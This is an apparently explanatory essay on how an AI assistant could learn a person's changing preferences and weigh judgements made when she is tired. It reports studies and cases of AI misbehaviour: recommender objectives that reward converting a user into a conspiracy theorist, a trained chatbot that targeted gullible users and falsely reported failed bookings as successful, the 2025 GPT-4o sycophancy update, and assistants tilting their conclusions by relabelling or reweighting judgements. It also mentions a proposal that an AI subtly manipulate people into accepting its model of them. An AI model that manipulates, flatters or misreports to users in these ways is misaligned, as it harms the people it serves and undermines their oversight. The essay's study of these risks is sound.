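Asking under good conditions can improve only the judgements that the assistant has yet to collect, and it already has 14 late ones from Ana. Suppose it gives every judgement full weight and asks her one question a week at breakfast, and she still favours saving five times in six. It will need about 12 weeks to become 98% sure that she prefers saving, whereas discarding the late judgements would make it that sure immediately. The assistant also can't choose when Ana shops. If it counts two purchases a week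 that she makes at night, and these lean towards spending as before, it will never become 98% sure that she prefers saving.

Asking under good conditions also can't protect against an influence that nobody has thought of. If Ana picked up a false belief from a chatbot, for instance, it will still affect her answers at breakfast, which the assistant trusts most. The assistant should therefore record the hour, the wording, who chose the options and what Ana had just been reading, even when nothing seems wrong. If she later discovers what misled her, the assistant can find and correct the affected judgements.

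## Whose verdict counts once the AI has changed the person?

Asking Ana at breakfast protects her only if the assistant hasn't already changed what she will say. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant ignores her instruction and supports her when she asks for fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

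Most value learning methods can't represent a change in what a person values, because they assign each person a single, fixed reward function. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that even personalized assistants aim to satisfy the preferences they have currently inferred, as if these would never change.

### A person whose values can change

Carroll and colleagues use a *dynamic reward model* instead. At each step, it records the state of the world and the person's *cognitive state*, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. When the AI acts, a transition rule gives the probabilities of the next world state and cognitive state. So an action can change both what happens to someone and how they judge it.

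In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary state. His two states evaluate the AI's actions very differently:

| Bob's state | Value of doing nothing | Value of showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

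Suppose the AI adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them. The first showing scores −100, because ordinary Bob judges it. Each later one scores 100, because by then he is a conspiracy theorist. Over n steps, the totals are:

showing every time: −100 + 100 × (n − 1)

doing nothing: 10 × n

Over two steps, showing scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, showing scores 100 and doing nothing scores 30, and the gap grows by 90 with every further step. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

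### The same numbers can describe a welcome change

Most people would say that the converted Bob's approval shouldn't count. But Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the sofa while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she is energetic, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she would want the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

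Many people who would protect Bob from the AI would let it nudge Diana. A rule based only on the numbers must treat both cases alike, so if these intuitions are right, it will give the wrong answer in one case.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends on how much the model leaves out. A fuller description could record, for instance, that Bob's new beliefs are false, but they doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that developers need to understand why someone's moral judgements changed. It suggests reweighting the data if the change is legitimate, and using methods that tolerate noise if the judgements are unstable.

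Self-distrust can supply some of the missing information. If Bob says in advance that he wouldn't trust himself as a conspiracy theorist, and Diana says that she doesn't trust herself when tired, their remarks distinguish the two cases. The dynamic reward model cannot directly store such a remark, because its reward functions evaluate what the AI does, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding evaluations of those changes.

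### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways for an AI in this model to choose whose evaluation to use at each step. The last column of this table shows what the AI would do under each one over three steps if Bob starts in his ordinary state.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Shows conspiracy theories |
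| Final reward | The person at the end | Shows conspiracy theories |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Nothing |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the AI | Nothing |
| Privileged reward | The person in one chosen state | Depends on the state chosen |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking only one step ahead | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI must not alter how they change | Nothing |
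| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Every state the person could reach, each with a veto | Nothing |

The five objectives that leave Bob alone also leave Diana on the sofa.

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning come close to *real-time reward* because they count each click when it happens. Carroll and colleagues consider people with two cognitive states who can't go back once they have changed. They prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the person's long-run average score is higher after it than it could be without it.

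A defender of real-time reward could reply that Bob is better off, and that he would have rated the first showing below −100 if he minded more. But the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the ratings also assumes that 100 points mean the same in both states. In another of the paper's examples, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced rates them at 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, yet real-time reward favours influence. Over three steps, constant inaction scores 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

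*Final reward* is based on the idea that people judge best in retrospect. It gives the AI even more freedom to influence them, because the earlier person's objections no longer count at all. Even with a single step, converting Bob scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10. Ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles this objective, since raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Hindsight ratings are also given at the end, so they can't protect a buyer whose standards the chatbot has changed.

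*Initial reward* gives the AI nothing to gain by making the person easier to please, but it can cause *lock-in*, where the AI keeps someone's preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who at first cares about delivering finished plates but not onions. Doing a task makes the player like it more, so delivering one onion would make them care equally about both. They would then spend less time on plates, which would lower the score by their original standard. The robot therefore has a reason to block the player from picking up an onion.

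If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his reward function, the AI will keep him one, and will convert him again if he recovers. Learning his preferences again later doesn't necessarily help, because by then he may ask for more of the same.

An AI that optimizes a person's initial reward can also push them away from the values they started with. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but it wouldn't make him happy, and he would come to dislike it. An AI that scores everything by his initial ambition will urge him to become a poet and remain one, even though he would rate each step at −10 once he was living that life.

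*Natural-shift reward* is meant to avoid lock-in by basing the standard on how the person would have changed without the AI. If Ana would have had a 20% chance of caring less about saving by next year, the assistant judges next year's events by giving her relaxed values a weight of 0.2 and her present values 0.8. The standard can change only as it would have without the AI, so the assistant gets no credit for helping people improve their values beyond that. It doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without intervention.

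### Self-distrust as a privileged state

*Privileged reward* uses the evaluations of one cognitive state throughout, and self-distrust can determine which one. When Ana's assistant discounts her late judgements and acts on what it has learned from her other judgements, it treats her rested state as the privileged one. Likewise, Bob could privilege his ordinary state and Diana her energetic one, and all three would then get what they asked for.

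Any fixed standard can have the problems of initial reward, even one taken from a good state. Suppose that evenings with certain friends would gradually make Ana enjoy spending. An assistant that judges everything by her present rested values has a reason to fill those evenings with other plans, just as the robot had a reason to guard the onions. If a very strict budget would build her savings fastest but make her sick of saving, the assistant would still recommend it, because it judges the budget by her present rested values.

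The assistant could instead use her rested values as they are on each date, so that a real change of mind counts. But then the assistant can gain by changing what she thinks when rested. A fixed standard protects her from that influence but risks locking in values she no longer holds. The assistant can't tell which standard she wants from a flag that only marks her rested judgements as trustworthy.

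### Looking less far ahead

Under *myopic reward*, the system does not convert ordinary Bob because the reward for doing so takes more than one step to arrive. However, some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait raises a user's engagement now and damages their trust later, so a myopic system has a reason to use it, while a system that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon can make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as encouraging addictive habits.

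It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a video site picks each video by predicting how long the whole session will last, and keeps retraining on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same behaviour as planning for the whole session.

*Constrained real-time reward* forbids the AI from altering the course of the person's cognitive states at all. In most of the paper's examples, this means the AI can't do anything.

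### Changes that every state would accept

Some AI systems are supposed to change people. A tutor that never influenced its students would be useless. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a test that permits influence if nobody loses by it:

a policy is unambiguously desirable if, under every reward function the person could come to have, its expected score is at least as high as that of doing nothing

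The full objective also rules out any policy if another policy that passes the test is at least as good for every state and better for at least one.

The test extends an idea from the ethics of nudging. Paul and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges it beneficial afterwards. Pettigrew objected that manipulation could produce that verdict, and suggested that the person should approve of the nudge both before and after it.

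The test works for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The Taylor who would be a cook and the Taylor who would be a teacher disagree about which career is best, but both agree with the undecided Taylor that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

This doesn't work for Bob. Over three steps, ordinary Bob scores constant showing at −300 and inaction at 30, while the conspiracy theorist scores them at 300 and −300. Even a single showing makes the result worse for ordinary Bob, so the AI has to do nothing. For the same reason, the AI can't nudge Diana.

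The AI usually does nothing because the person can veto an action from any state the AI could put them in, even one that only manipulation could produce. If a chatbot could turn Ana into someone who hates saving, that possible Ana could veto a savings plan today. *Constructive Alignment* concludes that this kind of robustness makes alignment trivial unless designers also say how to evaluate changes in preference. Self-distrust could help by excluding some of these states. If it excluded Diana's tired state, the trainer could nudge her. But the result would then depend on the choice of states to exclude, much as privileged reward depends on the choice of state to privilege.

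### Chatbots that learned whom to mislead

The examples so far show what an AI would do if it optimized perfectly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn such behaviour in practice. They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. These users asked for therapy-like support, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, or views on politics.

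The model had already been through safety training and at first showed almost no harmful behaviour in most settings. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because those users rewarded agreement. In the booking task, the tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training.

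Real users would often reject such replies, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The susceptible users had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

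This is a serious problem for any check based on averages. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change after training, and showed no difference at all when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harm to therapy users, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples.

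The researchers also had another language model remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data, which in effect gave the ratings of those conversations a β of zero. This filtering often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, for instance asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Neither remedy treated a user's dependence on the chatbot as a reason to discount their rating, as a flag for that condition would.

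When the researchers let a trained model reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. An AI's claim that it was acting in someone's interest when it influenced them is therefore poor evidence that it was.

The main weakness of the study is that the users were simulated, some of them unrealistically. It also provides more evidence about exploiting people's existing weaknesses than about changing their values. Only the advice task let the chatbot influence an action that affected the user's later ratings, and the simulation assumed that users would enjoy the harmful action. Training over longer conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't produce significantly more harm. These experiments therefore did little to test the gradual reshaping that makes Bob's case troubling.

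### The April 2025 sycophancy episode

A few months later, a related failure occurred in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind the product. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. According to the company's early assessment, this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

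Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the test results and users' reactions over the expert testers, and later called this the wrong decision. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

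OpenAI didn't measure how much each change contributed, so we can't blame the ratings alone. The episode is good evidence that users can approve of a model that serves them worse, but it doesn't show that the model changed what they valued.

More recent evidence comes from real users. Sharma and colleagues analysed ratings from Claude users and found that they were more favourable where the risk of distorted judgement was higher. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India, rather than simulated users. It measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how well they work, which matters because a model could try to manipulate people and fail.

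Personalization could make targeting easier. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports learning each person's preferences, but warns that a system could gradually shift those preferences in a profitable direction and then appear to serve that person's wishes. Such a system would have learned which arguments work on Ana, and might also detect when she is tired.

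### Removing the reward for influence

Another approach doesn't require designers to decide which changes are good. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) considers *delicate* parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. It is hard to say what we want for them, and deliberate influence can easily harm them. The aim is to remove any *instrumental control incentive* over them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the term by supposing that the AI could choose its effect on something separately from all its other effects. The AI has the incentive if that choice would matter to its score.

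A *path-specific objective* makes the answer no. It scores each action as follows:

score = expected reward if the world responds to the action, but the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action

In the paper's illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person beside a river is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. An agent with the new objective treats the person's position as delicate and calculates every score as if the person were still on the path. It gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route, because it responds to changes it had no incentive to cause.

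Decoupled approval, in which the person rates a different action from the one the AI took, is a special case where the rating is the delicate part. In Bob's case, the default action is to do nothing, and the AI then scores later steps by the evaluations of ordinary Bob, so it has no reason to convert him.

An AI can change someone by accident even when it has no incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulated recommender system with ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who clicked came back more often. The researchers treated users' tastes as delicate but let the system build loyalty. Tastes still changed, though more slowly than under ordinary training, and the recommendations showed no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations shifted tastes a little, and accurate ones shifted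 them faster because users saw more of the same topics.

The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended effects are unlikely to harm it. The paper suggests that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand influence from many directions. But it also points out that the content someone finds most interesting might happen to radicalize them. An AI could then radicalize them by recommending that content only because it is interesting.

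The objective also does not protect people who have already changed. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, whatever the reason, an AI that recalculates at every step will keep showing him conspiracy theories because he now wants them. Carroll and colleagues class this objective as a form of natural-shift reward, so it does not solve Derek's case either.

In practice, it is also hard to estimate how someone would have developed under the default action, as the AI has to do. Experiments can't generally establish this beyond a single step without further assumptions, though an accurate simulation can. Beliefs and preferences are also hard to observe.

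Finally, somebody has to decide which parts of a person are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a complicated ethical choice. If Ana's assistant treats her attitude to money as delicate but not her reliance on its advice, it has no incentive to make her want the coat, but it still has an incentive to make her stop checking what it tells her.

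## Who vouches for the judgement that other judgements are bad?

When Ana asked her assistant to discount her late judgements, her request was itself a judgement, made while she was rested. Suppose someone in condition D comes to distrust the judgements she makes in condition C. Her assistant should act on that distrust only if her judgement in D is sound. If she vouches for D as well, she does so in some condition E, and the same question arises about E. The chain can go on forever, loop back to an earlier condition, or stop at one that nobody has vouched for.

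In Ana's case, the chain of judgements about judgements could loop back after two steps. Late at night, she might say that her morning self is timid, saves out of fear and never enjoys anything. The assistant then has a verdict from each state against the other. It can't prefer the rested verdict for being a meta-preference, because the late one is a meta-preference too.

### Letting each state judge the other

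The assistant could ask Ana in both states how far to trust each of them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that she divides her trust like this:

| | Trust in the rested state | Trust in the late state |
|---|---|---|
| Ana when rested | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Ana late at night | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The assistant starts with equal weights and counts each answer according to the weight of the state Ana gave it in. The rested state's new weight is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. Repeating the step gives 0.725, then about 0.76, and the weights settle at 0.8 for the rested state and 0.2 for the late one. Another step leaves them unchanged, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the assistant uses these weights as values of β, the log odds that Ana prefers saving are 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, a probability of 0.83.

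This seems a sensible answer, but it depends on how modest Ana is late at night. With two states, the final weights follow a simple formula:

rested weight = L / (L + R)

Here L is the trust that late Ana places in her rested state, and R is the trust that rested Ana places in her late state. If late Ana trusts only herself, L is zero. The rested state's weight then shrinks by a tenth at each step until the late state has all the weight, and the probability that she prefers saving falls to 0.0003. This happens because rested Ana accepted that her late self might sometimes be right. If Ana trusts only her current self in both states, any division of the weight stays the same at each step, so the calculation gives no answer.

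A manipulator could exploit this without changing what Ana thinks about saving. A chatbot that flattered her late at night until L fell from 0.4 to 0.02 would raise the late state's weight from 0.2 to 0.83. If it instead made her doubt herself in the morning, raising R from 0.1 to 0.4, the two weights would be equal. How much a person trusts herself in some state is therefore poor evidence of how well she judges in it.

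### Trusting a later self

Philosophers have studied a simpler problem, in which someone decides now how far to trust beliefs she will hold later. The Reflection principle, which Ulysses had reason to violate, covers this case. In symbols, it reads:

P₀(A, given that P₁(A) = r) = r

P₀ is the probability she gives a claim now, and P₁ is the probability she will give it later. If she learns that tomorrow she will think rain 25% likely, she should think it 25% likely today.

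Van Fraassen (1995), who originated the principle, supports it in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* with the example of a weather forecaster. At six in the evening, the forecaster announces a 50% chance of rain. His own procedures guarantee that his morning forecast will be below 20%, whatever data come in overnight. He should clearly lower the evening forecast at once.

Ulysses under the Sirens' spell is a harder case. Van Fraassen replies that some later states don't contain the person's own opinions at all, just as words planted by a hypnotist don't. He thinks people who keep some control should commit to changing their minds only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that his own diet will soon be deficient. The scientist should resolve to take extra care, rather than predict his future opinion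 as he might predict grey hair.

This defence is least convincing for what van Fraassen calls the cases around the middle, which include fatigue, alcohol and infatuation. Ana's late choices are her own, and she has presumably resolved before to be careful. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006), Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and certain that he can drive perfectly, but he is reasonable to doubt now that he will be able to. Elga concludes that people should often defer to their later selves only in part, as they would to an adviser with imperfect judgement, but leaves open how to assess an adviser's judgement.

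Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, gives a formula for partial deference:

P₀(A, given that P₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which she now expects r to overstate what her later evidence will support. In one example, a magician called Persi is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% sure that he knows, and if he doesn't, he will guess. He is so eloquent that you will believe him completely whether or not he knows. If he says heads, there is a 95% chance that he is right, counting lucky guesses, so D is 0.05. If you learn now that you will become certain of heads, you should be 95% confident that the coin landed heads. In another example, a drug will make you 99% sure that you can fly by flapping your arms. D then cancels the drug's whole effect, so you should keep your current opinion.

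D is more like the push in the choice formula than like β, because it has a direction. Briggs points out that D can be near zero even for someone who expects to reason badly, if her errors are equally likely to go either way. Ana would need a D if her errors consistently leaned one way. Suppose that late at night she is always 90% sure she will wear a new coat every week, but she has done so with only 30% of the coats she bought at that hour. D is then 0.6, and her assistant can calculate it from a record of what she wore.

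The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it can't be wrong, but it doesn't determine whom to trust. It calculates D from what the person believes now, so if Ana used it at midnight to assess the opinions she will have at breakfast, she could get an equally large correction in the opposite direction.

### Is it irrational to distrust a later self?

According to an old argument, people who violate Reflection are irrational because someone could take their money. Van Fraassen gives a version about preferences. A boy values one block as much as three marbles, but knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. He would sell three marbles for one block now and buy them back next year for nine blocks. He would then have the marbles he started with and eight fewer blocks.

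Van Fraassen no longer relies on such arguments, and Briggs explains what is wrong with this one. Some guaranteed losses reveal beliefs that contradict one another, but others reveal only *self-doubt*, the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent. This suspicion is consistent and often correct, and a person who knows that somebody may slip her the drug ought to doubt herself in this way. *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that many of Briggs's counterexamples to Reflection need adjusting before they work, but agrees that people can violate the principle without being incoherent. So Ana isn't irrational to ask for a flag, though a shop that knows about her two states could still profit from them.

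### Putting meta-preferences in order

Armstrong's method for combining a person's preferences avoids loops by ordering meta-preferences so that each one may refer only to those below it. The assistant combines the top level first, uses the result to adjust the weights one level down, and continues until it reaches ordinary preferences.

Without this rule, some meta-preferences would change their own weight. "I want simple values" is itself a simple preference, so it could keep increasing its own weight. "I want complex values" is also simple, so it could reduce its own weight to zero.

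The ordering works for chains, but Ana's two verdicts form a loop. Her morning flag covers what she says at night, including her complaint about mornings, and that complaint covers what she says in the morning, including the flag. Whichever verdict the assistant ranks lower loses its force. The rule requires a ranking but doesn't determine which one is right.

Some preferences don't fit into any ordering because they refer to the result of the learning process. If Ana tells her assistant to reject whatever it concludes about her, any conclusion that includes this wish would require the assistant to reject that conclusion. Armstrong thinks logicians can probably deal with outright paradoxes, and worries more about how people will ordinarily react. Armstrong expects that people will almost inevitably say no when an AI tells them what they really want, because nearly everyone has at least a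 weak wish to reject values that something else has worked out for them.

He suggests involving people in building the model of their preferences, so that it feels less imposed on them. He also suggests that if the result is fairly safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader objected that people who found out would trust the AI less and rebel more, and asked why people shouldn't simply change the model when they disagree with it. The reader's approach is better for Ana, because her refusal may be the only sign that the assistant has misunderstood her. If the assistant talks her out of it, her agreement no longer shows whether the assistant understood her.

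### Starting from a privileged time

The assistant could instead end the chain by setting a cutoff at the date it began advising Ana. It would accept whatever she had said about her own judgement before then, and count later verdicts only if they met conditions she had set by that date. This protects her from the assistant itself, which can't have influenced what she said before it arrived.

It offers no protection against whatever influenced her earlier. If Ana had just read a frightening article about debt, her starting verdict would favour saving for a reason she might soon reject. The assistant could use an average over a longer period to avoid giving too much weight to momentary urges, but Armstrong notes that this leaves more room for manipulation and drift. As with Carroll's initial reward, the assistant may also enforce a standard that Ana has outgrown.

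A starting date is still useful if the assistant treats it as a reason to ask again rather than as the final word. If Ana's view of her late judgements changes after months of the assistant's advice, the assistant should find out why before it drops the flag.

### Agreement among many conditions

The mutual-trust calculation improves if the assistant adds a third state, such as Ana's lunch hour, and ignores what she says about the state she is currently in. Suppose that in the morning and at lunchtime she gives 0.9 of her trust to the other daytime state and 0.1 to the late-night one. Late at night, she divides her trust equally between morning and lunchtime. The weights then settle at about 45% for morning, 45% for lunchtime and 9% for late night, regardless of how confident she feels late at night.

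But the assistant has to decide what counts as a separate condition. If it splits the night into "after midnight" and "after two", and Ana in each condition trusts only her judgement in the other, those two conditions will together end up with all the weight. Bernheim and Rangel's warning about counting choices also applies to counting verdicts.

Agreement also can't expose a false belief that lasts all day. It helps most against influences that wear off sooner, such as tiredness or a sales pitch.

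### Asking an idealised self

Many philosophers would appeal to a better judge than Ana is in any of her actual states. On this view, she should value whatever she would value if she were fully informed, clear-headed and consistent, and had as much time to think as she wanted. Her rested self would then have authority only as an approximation to this *idealised* self.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once regarded something like this view as his best guess about ethics, but has since criticised it thoroughly. The view is attractive because it allows that people can be wrong about what they value, as they can be wrong about facts. But facts don't depend on how we investigate them, so we can judge a method by whether it finds the truth. On this view, only the verdict of Ana's idealised self settles what she should value, so we can't choose a way of idealising her by checking whether it gets the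 right answer.

Giving a person more information doesn't settle which of her judgements to trust. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no errors of fact or logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now considers that change brainwashing, though after reading the novel she would consider it an insight. Full information seems to include having read the novel, so her fully informed self could be an egoist. The order in which she learns things may also affect her conclusions, so two fully informed versions of her could disagree.

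Full information would also require a mind quite unlike a person's. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that the present Carlsmith can't understand. The present Carlsmith would prefer happy puppies, and he can't tell whether the other version has seen something precious or has just become alien.

If the assistant asks Ana which way of idealising her she prefers, it is relying on her actual judgement again. She may be undecided, and it isn't obvious why her preferences about procedures should overrule her preferences about coats. If it asks her idealised self, it must already know how to idealise her. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the best voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. It also isn't enough for the idealised self to approve of the process that produced her, because a person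 brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing, and the late state that trusts only itself would pass the same test.

Adding more checks doesn't end the chain. If ten copies of Ana think for a thousand years, and ten more check every step, we can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or another layer of checking.

Carlsmith accepts that different ways of idealising a person may agree on a lot. Hardly any version of him would devote its life to eating bricks, so he can safely treat doing so as a mistake. An assistant could use idealised reflection to rule out options that nearly every careful version of Ana would reject, but it shouldn't expect this to give an answer about the coat. Carlsmith concludes that imagined selves can advise a person, but she has to choose how much authority to give them.

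A reader of his essay proposed taking small steps, with the person approving each one before taking the next. For Ana, a good night's sleep is one such step, and she can inspect the result. A long series of approved steps could still lead to an outcome she would now hate, so the early steps deserve more trust than the later ones.

### Can self-distrust undermine itself?

Some kinds of self-distrust can't be held consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the *anti-expert* about a claim, a person who either believes the claim when it is false or fails to believe it when it is true. If Ana believes that a coat is waterproof, and knows that she believes it, she can't consistently think she is an anti-expert on the question, because that would mean thinking the coat isn't waterproof. But at breakfast she can consistently think that she is an anti-expert at midnight. This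 is a good reason to flag judgements made in a given condition, such as fatigue, from outside that condition.

A milder doubt can cause trouble too. Suppose that at one in the morning Ana says, "Halve the weight of whatever I tell you at this hour." This covers the remark itself. If the assistant obeys, her late remarks get a weight of 0.5. But then this one has only half its force, so the assistant should move halfway back to full weight, to 0.75. The remark now has more force, which brings the weight down to 0.625, and so on. The weight w settles where

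w = w × 0.5 + (1 − w) × 1

which gives two-thirds.

*Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen, 2013) discusses the same equation in a puzzle about disagreement. Connie believes that people should become less confident when an equally good thinker disagrees with them. She then meets an equally good thinker who rejects this rule. The philosopher Matt Weiner calculated that if she starts out certain of the rule, she should end up two-thirds confident in it. Christensen finds this odd, because the more confident Connie is in the rule, the more it lowers her confidence in it. Two-thirds is a stable answer, but the calculation doesn't give her a good reason to adopt it.

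Some philosophers consider such rules incoherent, since a rule that sometimes recommends a rival rule gives two incompatible instructions. Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, avoids this by arguing that people should compromise on many subjects but make an exception for views about how to respond to disagreement. Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, replies that nobody has justified the exception. Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, describes a related problem that most of the proposed solutions don't address.

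Ana's original flag avoids the puzzle because she set it when rested and it covers only late judgements. When she asks for a flag late at night, the assistant has a better reason than Elga's to make an exception. The sleep experiments suggest that tired people tend to underestimate their decline, so someone who says she is too tired to judge is more likely to be understating the problem than inventing it. This gives the assistant no reason to trust a late request to remove a flag, which is another reason to make flags easier to add than to remove, unless someone has been encouraging her to doubt herself.

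Evidence from outside the suspect judgement can also stop the chain. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond her planned one. She then notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where lack of oxygen can impair people's thinking without their realising it. She should doubt her calculation even if it is correct. Repeating it won't help much, because any impairment could affect the second attempt too. But a sensor on her finger can measure the oxygen in her blood, and a colleague on the ground, who isn't affected by the altitude, can do the calculation.

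Roush (2009), in *Second guessing*, argues that self-doubt has a principled stopping point. One approach in the literature treats people like measuring instruments and matches their confidence to their likely reliability. Ana's assistant could do this for her factual beliefs, using her hours of sleep and her record of correct predictions. But such a record can't establish whether she should prefer a coat or savings. For that question, the chain of judgements about judgements ends when Ana decides which of her states should represent her preferences. The assistant should record when she decided and who had been advising her, so that she can reconsider the decision later.

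## What goes wrong when the AI decides which judgements count?

After Ana has decided that her rested self should represent her, someone still has to turn that decision into weights and apply them to each new judgement. If the assistant does this, it can change its conclusion about her without inventing or altering any of her choices.

AI systems already make similar decisions about the data that trains other systems. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a way to reduce human labelling. The researchers trained a reward model on two public datasets of human preferences, then reversed the labels that conflicted with the model's predictions. They reversed 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other, and treated the altered labels as the truth in all their experiments. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reduced 40 million preference pairs to 26 million, mostly in a stage where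 AI models did all the checking. Pairs originally labelled by people went through a separate stage that included human annotators.

Such cleaning can improve the data. Models trained on the reversed labels scored 55.7 and 60.2 on the two datasets, compared with 51.0 and 59.4 for models trained on the original labels. But like the signed-trust method, this method favours the majority judgement. Applied to Ana's 20 unweighted judgements, it would reverse her votes for saving, so that all 20 favoured spending.

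### Three ways to tilt the result

The assistant can influence the result by choosing the weight. Ana told it to count her late judgements for less, which it can do with a late β either above or below 0.5, but the verdict reverses at 0.5.

The assistant can also choose when to ask, and it can reverse the verdict by asking Ana more often at night. Even with a late β of 0.25, enough extra late judgements in the same proportions outweigh the rested ones. The assistant could do this without faking any of Ana's answers or failing to discount the late ones.

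Finally, the assistant can choose how to label a judgement. Suppose three of the votes Ana cast for saving while rested were refusals of coats the assistant had recommended. Because she answered curtly, it labels them "fatigue" and also gives them a β of 0.25. The probability that she prefers saving falls from 0.88 to 0.44. Nobody measured how tired she was, so she would have difficulty disproving the label.

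Filters for bad raters often make a similar mistake by removing honest people who disagree with the majority. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found this when they tested several filters on two datasets in which the original researchers had identified the careless or dishonest raters. Once the filters had removed more than about 5% of raters, the average label moved further from the honest raters' average. Most bad raters answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer, but the filters were designed on the assumption that bad raters answer erratically. Simulations in *NUTMEG* (2025) show that standard models of rater reliability can lead a developer to mistake systematic disagreement for poor work.

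A cap on the total weight of judgements made under each condition would stop the assistant from gaining anything by asking more often. Ana's 14 late judgements have a total weight of 14 × 0.25 = 3.5. With the cap set at 3.5, 28 late judgements would have a weight of 0.125 each, and 42 would have about 0.083 each.

| What the assistant does | Probability that Ana prefers saving, no cap | With late judgements capped at 3.5 |
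|---|---|---|
| Uses the original 20 judgements | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Asks 14 more times late at night | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Asks 28 more times late at night | 0.12 | 0.88 |
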